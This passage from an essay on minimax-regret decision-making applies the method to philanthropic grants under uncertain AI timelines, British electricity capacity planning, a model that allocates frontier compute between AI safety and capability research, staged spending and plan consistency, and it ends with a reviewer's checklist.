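If the estimates run from 40% to 55%, the rules may disagree, but the choice makes little difference to the expected payoff. A's expected payoff is at most 1.2 units below L's, and L's is at most 1.35 units below A's. The trustees could reasonably decide on practical grounds, such as which cause has better staff.

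The case for using regret is strongest when the range is wide, say from 20% to 65%, and nobody can justify a figure within it. An average such as 42% would look precise, but it would mostly reflect which forecasters the trustees consulted. At 42%, L has the lower expected regret, 5.9 against 6.4. If the trustees can divide the grant, the 53:47 split has an expected regret of 4.2 whatever the value of p, so they can choose it without agreeing on timelines first.

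Transformative AI arrives on the same date for every grant, so a foundation that makes a hundred grants like A has in effect made one large bet. Many people accept expected value because good and bad luck even out over a large number of grants, but that reason doesn't apply when all the grants depend on the same date. The bet may still be right, since the theoretical case for expected utility doesn't rely on repetition. But a board that wants some protection against being wrong has to divide its money between causes that do well under different arrival dates.

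## Checking the table and revising it as the years pass

The menu, the dates and the unit of loss can each affect which option gets the grant, and their effects interact. With the finest set of dates, the table favours A when the menu has only A and L, but favours L when the patient fund P is added. A funder should therefore test the changes in combination, which in this example means 12 versions (two menus, three sets of dates and two units of loss).

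P needs payoffs for the extra dates. Suppose it achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives in 2028, 2030 or 2032, 6 units of good if it arrives in 2055 and 18 if it arrives in 2085. These last two payoffs average 12, its old payoff for 2070. The table gives each option's largest regret, in units of good or in millions of dollars from a $100 million budget. The last column shows how the 53:47 split between A and L, the best division for the base table, does in each version.

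| Unit | Menu | Dates | A | L | P | Choice | 53:47 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | A, L | 2030, 2070 | 8 | 9 | – | A | 4.2 |
| Welfare | A, L | 2030, 2055, 2085 | 12 | 9 | – | L | 6.4 |
| Welfare | A, L | 2028, 2032, 2055, 2085 | 12 | 17 | – | A | 8.0 |
| Welfare | A, L, P | 2030, 2070 | 10 | 9 | 15 | L | 6.2 |
| Welfare | A, L, P | 2030, 2055, 2085 | 18 | 9 | 15 | L | 12.4 |
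| Welfare | A, L, P | 2028, 2032, 2055, 2085 | 18 | 17 | 24 | L | 12.4 |
| Resources | A, L | 2030, 2070 | $80m | $60m | – | L | $42m |
| Resources | A, L | 2030, 2055, 2085 | $100m | $60m | – | L | $53m |
| Resources | A, L | 2028, 2032, 2055, 2085 | $100m | $71m | – | L | $53m |
| Resources | A, L, P | 2030, 2070 | $83m | $60m | $100m | L | $52m |
| Resources | A, L, P | 2030, 2055, 2085 | $100m | $60m | $100m | L | $69m |
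| Resources | A, L, P | 2028, 2032, 2055, 2085 | $100m | $71m | $100m | L | $69m |

L wins ten versions and A wins two, but that count is not evidence for L, because whoever designs the check chooses the versions and, in this case, also invented the payoffs. Six of L's wins depend on the single decision to measure losses in resources, so none of those six holds for a funder who rejects that unit.

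The choice of dates matters in the same way. The second set of dates splits only the late column. If the check instead used 2028, 2032 and 2070, which split only the early column, A would win four of the 12 versions, all of them among the six that measure welfare. One of L's other wins, on the finest set of dates with P available, depends on P's 18 units for 2085. If that figure were below 17, A would win that version.

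The table is more useful for showing what the trustees need to settle. If they count losses in resources, they choose L and can stop arguing about P and the dates. If they count welfare and P is feasible, they choose L with any of the three sets of dates. They have to decide how finely to divide the dates only if they count welfare and P is not feasible.

The split's largest regret is smaller than the winning option's in ten versions. That count has the same weakness, but the sizes of the regrets are informative. Across the six welfare versions, the split's regret never exceeds 12.4, while L's reaches 17 and A's reaches 18.

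### How wrong each payoff can be

All 12 versions take the basic payoffs as given. A second check measures how far each payoff in the base table could move, with the other three fixed, before the choice changed.

| Payoff | Value | Welfare choice switches to L | Resource choice switches to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2030 | 15 | Below 14 | Above 30 |
| A, 2070 | 2 | Below 1 | Above 4 |
| L, 2030 | 6 | Above 7 | Below 3 |
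| L, 2070 | 10 | Above 11 | Below 5 |

Under welfare regret, a 7% error in A's payoff for 2030 is enough to change the choice. Nobody can estimate the effects of a grant that precisely, so the base table can't reliably show which option is better. Under resource regret, a single payoff would have to be wrong by a factor of two to change the choice, but several moderate errors together could also change it, especially if one enthusiastic person estimated both of A's payoffs.

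### Least worst regret in British electricity planning

Britain has used minimax regret for more than a decade to decide how much electricity generating capacity to secure. National Grid used to do the analysis, and the publicly owned National Energy System Operator (NESO) does it now. The planners list scenarios for a future winter, including variations such as severe cold. For each scenario they work out what every level of capacity would cost:

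cost = £17,000 × (megawatt-hours of demand not met) + £49,000 × (megawatts secured)

National Grid used these prices in 2015. The planners turn these costs into regrets and apply the minimax regret rule. In 2015 they considered only 19 levels, each just enough to meet the legal reliability standard of no more than three expected hours of shortfall a year in one of the 19 scenarios. They recommended 47.9 gigawatts, which Zachary found was very close to the 47.8 that the rule gives when any level is allowed.

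The low-demand and cold-winter scenarios determined the 47.8-gigawatt answer, and Zachary also worked out what odds would justify it. If only those two scenarios were possible, a planner minimising expected cost would choose 47.8 gigawatts when the chance of low demand was 68% and the chance of a cold winter was 32%. Low demand has to be about twice as likely because a shortage is so expensive. At 47.8 gigawatts, a little more capacity saves about twice as much in the cold winter as it wastes when demand is low.

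Trustees can use implied odds in the same way. The 53:47 split implies a 47% chance of early arrival, and a board that finds this figure absurd should reconsider the split.

National Grid also left one scenario out of its final analysis because a government department had supplied it and the advice had to be independent. The omission didn't change the regret result, since the scenario wasn't one of the two extremes. For a planner who gave the main scenarios equal probability, the omission would have raised the answer from 47.7 to 48.0 gigawatts.

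To reduce this dependence on extremes, Anderson and Zachary recommend the limits on probabilities described earlier, with each extreme variant tied to a core scenario. The planner then chooses the option with the smallest expected regret under the worst probabilities the limits allow. Anderson and Zachary prove that, with n quantities to choose and strictly convex costs, at most n + 1 groups of scenarios determine the answer. But several scenarios within each group can contribute, so the result depends less on any one of them.

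In the running example, 2085 could be an extreme variant of 2070. Adding it to the base table with no limit on its probability raises A's largest regret to 12, and L wins. If the trustees agree that 2085 is no more likely than 2070, A's worst expected regret is 10, the average of 8 and 12, so L still wins. If they agree that 2085 is less than a third as likely, A's worst expected regret falls below 9 and A wins. The remedy has the trustees judge how plausible 2085 is rather than decide whether to include it, and that judgement is easier to defend in public.

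British planners are now moving away from the regret rule. The government's independent Panel of Technical Experts (2026) reports that NESO increasingly uses statistical simulations to account for demand and for failures to deliver promised capacity, which leaves fewer scenarios in the regret calculation. As a result, NESO has started adding a margin to the regret result. For the winter of 2027–28, it recommended buying 5.0 gigawatts in the final auction, including a margin of 0.4 gigawatts to keep the system as secure as in earlier years. The Panel of Technical Experts (2025) had supported the first such margin a year earlier.

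The panel accepts the margin but recommends that NESO clarify how the method will become fully statistical. It also recommends that NESO and the government consider a more formal way of setting margins. It still wants the government to consider updating the reliability standard to reflect the level of risk accepted in past decisions, and notes that the prices for shortages and new capacity are more than ten years old. Similarly, if a foundation regularly adjusts its table's answer, the adjustment has become part of the rule, so the trustees should write it down and justify it.

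### Dividing computing power before anyone knows how safety research works

In a recent application to AI, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks how a regulator should divide a leading AI company's computing power among making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. The regulator sets these shares before learning how well safety research works.

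The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when it surpasses top experts. At full speed this takes 18 months, with 50% of computing power going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. On that path, the model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gan takes this figure from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate.

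The columns of Gan's table are 13 possible safety technologies instead of arrival dates. One is a baseline, nine change a single feature of it, and three combine several changes. For instance, safety research might be a quarter as productive, its results might transfer poorly to stronger models, or danger might continue after the period ends. Regret is the chance of catastrophe under a given division, minus the lowest chance the regulator could have achieved by knowing the technology in advance. Gan calculated it for 11,804 divisions. The chosen one had to keep customers' losses within a fixed limit and delay progress by no more than 12 months, whichever technology turned out to be real.

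If customers can immediately use the computing power that capability research no longer needs at the end, the rule leaves capability research at 50%, raises safety research to 14.5% and gives customers 35.5%. Some of the results are:

| Safety technology | Risk at full speed | Risk under the chosen shares | Regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
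| Danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| As above, and safety work scales with total computing power | 59.22% | 36.18% | 5.90 |

If customers can't use the extra computing power, the rule cuts capability research to 41%, and the worst regret is 4.86 points.

Not knowing how productive safety research is causes almost no regret here, because nearly the same shares are best whether it works well or badly. In the ten technologies where safety research doesn't advance capability, the regret is at most 0.28 points for every budget and continuation that Gan considers. Regret is much larger when safety research also makes models more capable (capability spillovers). Progress is then faster than planned, so customers lose less, and an informed regulator would put the savings into more safety research. The regulator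 can't promise that extra research in advance, because without spillovers it would break the limit on customers' losses.

The 5.90 points are therefore measured against a division that the regulator couldn't safely have chosen. That comparison is defensible if the aim is to decide which information is worth buying. Learning whether spillovers exist would cut the worst regret from 5.90 points to zero, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would leave it unchanged. Before paying for a study of an uncertain payoff, a foundation could check how much learning that payoff would reduce its worst regret.

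Shares with zero regret can still leave a high risk of catastrophe. If danger continues afterwards, the chosen shares are the best available, but the chance of catastrophe is still 99.25%. Gan also warns that measuring regret in percentage points compresses differences between probabilities close to 100%. In this case, the chosen shares lower the risk by only 0.73 percentage points, but they raise the chance of survival more than thirtyfold, from 0.02% to 0.75%. A measure based on cumulative hazard, which tracks such ratios, could rank the divisions differently. Choosing between these measures is the same kind of decision as choosing between welfare and resource regret.

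Gan also repeated the exercise with 12 changes to the model's other assumptions. The regret never exceeded 1.13 points without spillovers and was between 7.2 and 10.7 points with them. Reporting the range of regrets is more informative than counting how often each division wins.

### Spending in stages

A funder who is unsure about the date may want to keep some money back. Suppose the trustees give half the budget to A now and hold the other half until 2031, when they will fund L if transformative AI hasn't arrived. If it arrives in 2030, only the half spent on A does any good, and the payoff is 7.5. If it arrives in 2070, the half spent on A yields 1 and the half spent on L yields 5, so the payoff is 6.

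| Plan | Payoff, 2030 | Payoff, 2070 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to A now, half to L in 2031 | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Half to A and half to L now | 10.5 | 6 | 4.5 |

Waiting loses 3 units if AI arrives in 2030 and gains nothing if it arrives in 2070. By 2031 the trustees will know whether AI arrived in 2030, but if it did, they will learn it too late to act on it. Holding money back helps only if the money grows or if new information arrives in time to improve the later choice.

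If the held money earns 5% a year for five years, the payoff from waiting rises from 6 to about 7.4 if transformative AI arrives in 2070. Waiting then has a higher expected payoff if the chance of arrival in 2030 is below about 32%. Waiting is still a poor way to limit regret, because it does worst if AI arrives in 2030, and growth doesn't raise the payoff in that case.

Information can be more valuable. Suppose that in 2028 the trustees will see evidence that points to the right date four times in five, and that a grant to A made then would be 80% as effective as one made now if transformative AI arrives in 2030. They split half the budget between A and L now, at about 68:32, and in 2028 give the other half to whichever cause the evidence favours. Their average regret is about 3.5 whichever arrival date is correct, compared with 4.2 for the best immediate split. The advantage could easily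 disappear if the evidence were weaker or the late grant less effective.

Delay can also have drawbacks. In Gan's model, early safety research protects against every later danger. Moving it towards the start of the period lowers the chance of catastrophe from about 58% to 51%, at the same cost to customers. Britain buys electricity capacity in two auctions, one held four years ahead and the other a year ahead. Planners know more by the second auction, but fewer technologies can take part. In 2026 NESO moved some expected purchases into the earlier auction, and the Panel of Technical Experts agreed.

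### Why plans change without a good reason

Spending in stages works only if the trustees later do what they planned. Minimax regret can lead them to change the plan, because the choice it recommends depends on which options are available, and options disappear as time passes. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2016) uses minimax regret to explain procrastination.

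A student has two days before an exam that may be hard or easy. Playing is enjoyable, but studying matters if the exam is hard. These payoffs fit the conditions in their example:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Play both days | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The student plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. If the student drops that option from the table, the best payoff for a hard exam falls from 6 to 3. The largest regret is now 2 for studying and 1 for playing, so the student plays again, despite having learned nothing new about the exam.

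If the student keeps the lost plan as a benchmark, the regrets are still 3 and 4, so the student studies. Halpern and Leung prove that this works in general. If the benchmark menu stays the same and no new information arrives, regrets don't change, so removing options can't alter the ranking of those that remain.

New information can cause reversals even with a fixed menu. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of AI arriving in 2030 at 40%. A's expected regret is then 4.8 and L's is 3.6, so the trustees plan to fund L. But the forecasters disagree about what a proposed AI treaty would mean. The first thinks it has a 60% chance of being signed and would delay AI until 2070, while without it AI will arrive in 2030. The second gives the treaty a 40% chance and thinks governments will sign only if AI is already too close to stop, so a treaty would mean arrival in 2030 and no treaty would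 mean 2070.

Whether or not governments sign, one forecaster will then be certain of 2030 and the other of 2070. The worst expected regret will be 8 for A and 9 for L, so the trustees can predict before hearing the news that they will switch to A.

Weighting the forecasters by how well they predicted the news prevents the reversal here. The first forecaster gave a 60% chance that governments would sign and the second gave 40%, so if governments sign, the weights become 1 and 0.67. A's weighted regret is then 8 and L's is 6, so the trustees keep to L. They also keep to L if governments don't sign. Weighting doesn't always prevent a reversal, and Halpern and Leung give conditions on the forecasts that guarantee consistency. Roughly, the trustees must also count mixed forecasts, such as one that combines what the first forecaster expects if there is a treaty with what the second expects if there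 isn't. The range for early arrival would then be 0% to 100% from the start, and the trustees would choose A both before and after the news.

Many decision theorists say a lost option should come off the menu, because money can go only to options that still exist. But Halpern and Leung show that dropping lost options makes some plans impossible to follow. Two problems can offer the same remaining choices but have different best plans because of an option that has gone, so someone who forgets that option can't tell which plan to follow. Halpern and Leung also mention a compromise that gives recently lost options more weight than older ones.

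Another approach is to predict one's later choices and rule out any plan one won't carry out. A student who expects to play on the second day would rule out the plan of playing on the first day and studying on the second.

I think a foundation's trustees should keep the old benchmark if they are carrying out a plan and have learned nothing relevant, because the withdrawal of a proposal they had already rejected is no reason to move the money. If they have new money or new evidence about the payoffs, they should draw up a new table from the options that exist now. The simplest way to protect the plan is to sign a binding grant agreement at the first meeting, if they don't expect to learn anything worth waiting for.

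### Revising the table

A table about arrival dates goes out of date quickly. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast substantially between August and November 2026, and any date in the table may pass without transformative AI arriving. If it has not arrived by 2031, the 2030 column has to be removed. L has no regret in the remaining 2070 column, so L is the choice under the rule.

The trustees will probably want a new early date, such as 2036. If they reuse the old payoffs, A wins again by one unit and will keep winning each time they repeat this. That may be right if good forecasts still support an early date. But they need to estimate the payoffs again, because A's earlier grants may have already funded the best projects. They should also record that the first early date was wrong.

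The Panel of Technical Experts recommends that NESO separate each year's change in its peak demand forecasts into changes of method, recalculated parameters, new data and real changes in demand. A foundation can do the same with its regret table by making one change at a time and recording the choice after each. If the grant moves from A to L only when someone replaces welfare regret with resource regret, the move came from a change of method rather than news about AI.

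British practice is also a good model for outside review. The panel questions NESO while the analysis is under way, publishes its advice and follows up on its earlier recommendations, which numbered 107 by 2025. Because NESO would take some of the blame for a blackout but pays nothing for buying too much capacity, the panel presumes that it has a slight tendency to buy too much. The government makes the final decision. In *Security of Electricity Supply* (2026), a letter of 14 July about the auctions, the minister Michael Shanks confirms that he reviewed both NESO's report and the panel's advice.

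### A reviewer's checklist

1. Recalculate the regrets. Does every date have at least one option with zero regret, and none with negative regret?
2. Which two or three payoffs decide the result, and how far would each have to move to change it?
3. Would the trustees fund every option on the menu if it won, and who proposed the ones that lost?
4. Did the funder fix the dates and the menu before estimating the payoffs?
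5. Does the choice change between welfare and resource regret? If so, why did the trustees prefer one unit?
6. What chance of early arrival would justify the choice in expectation, and does anyone on the board believe it?
7. How bad is the outcome on each date, even where the regret is zero?
8. If the plan holds money back, what will the trustees learn, and will they learn it in time to act?
9. What has changed since the last version: the method, the estimates, the evidence or the options?
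10. Does anyone who prepared the table gain from the result?
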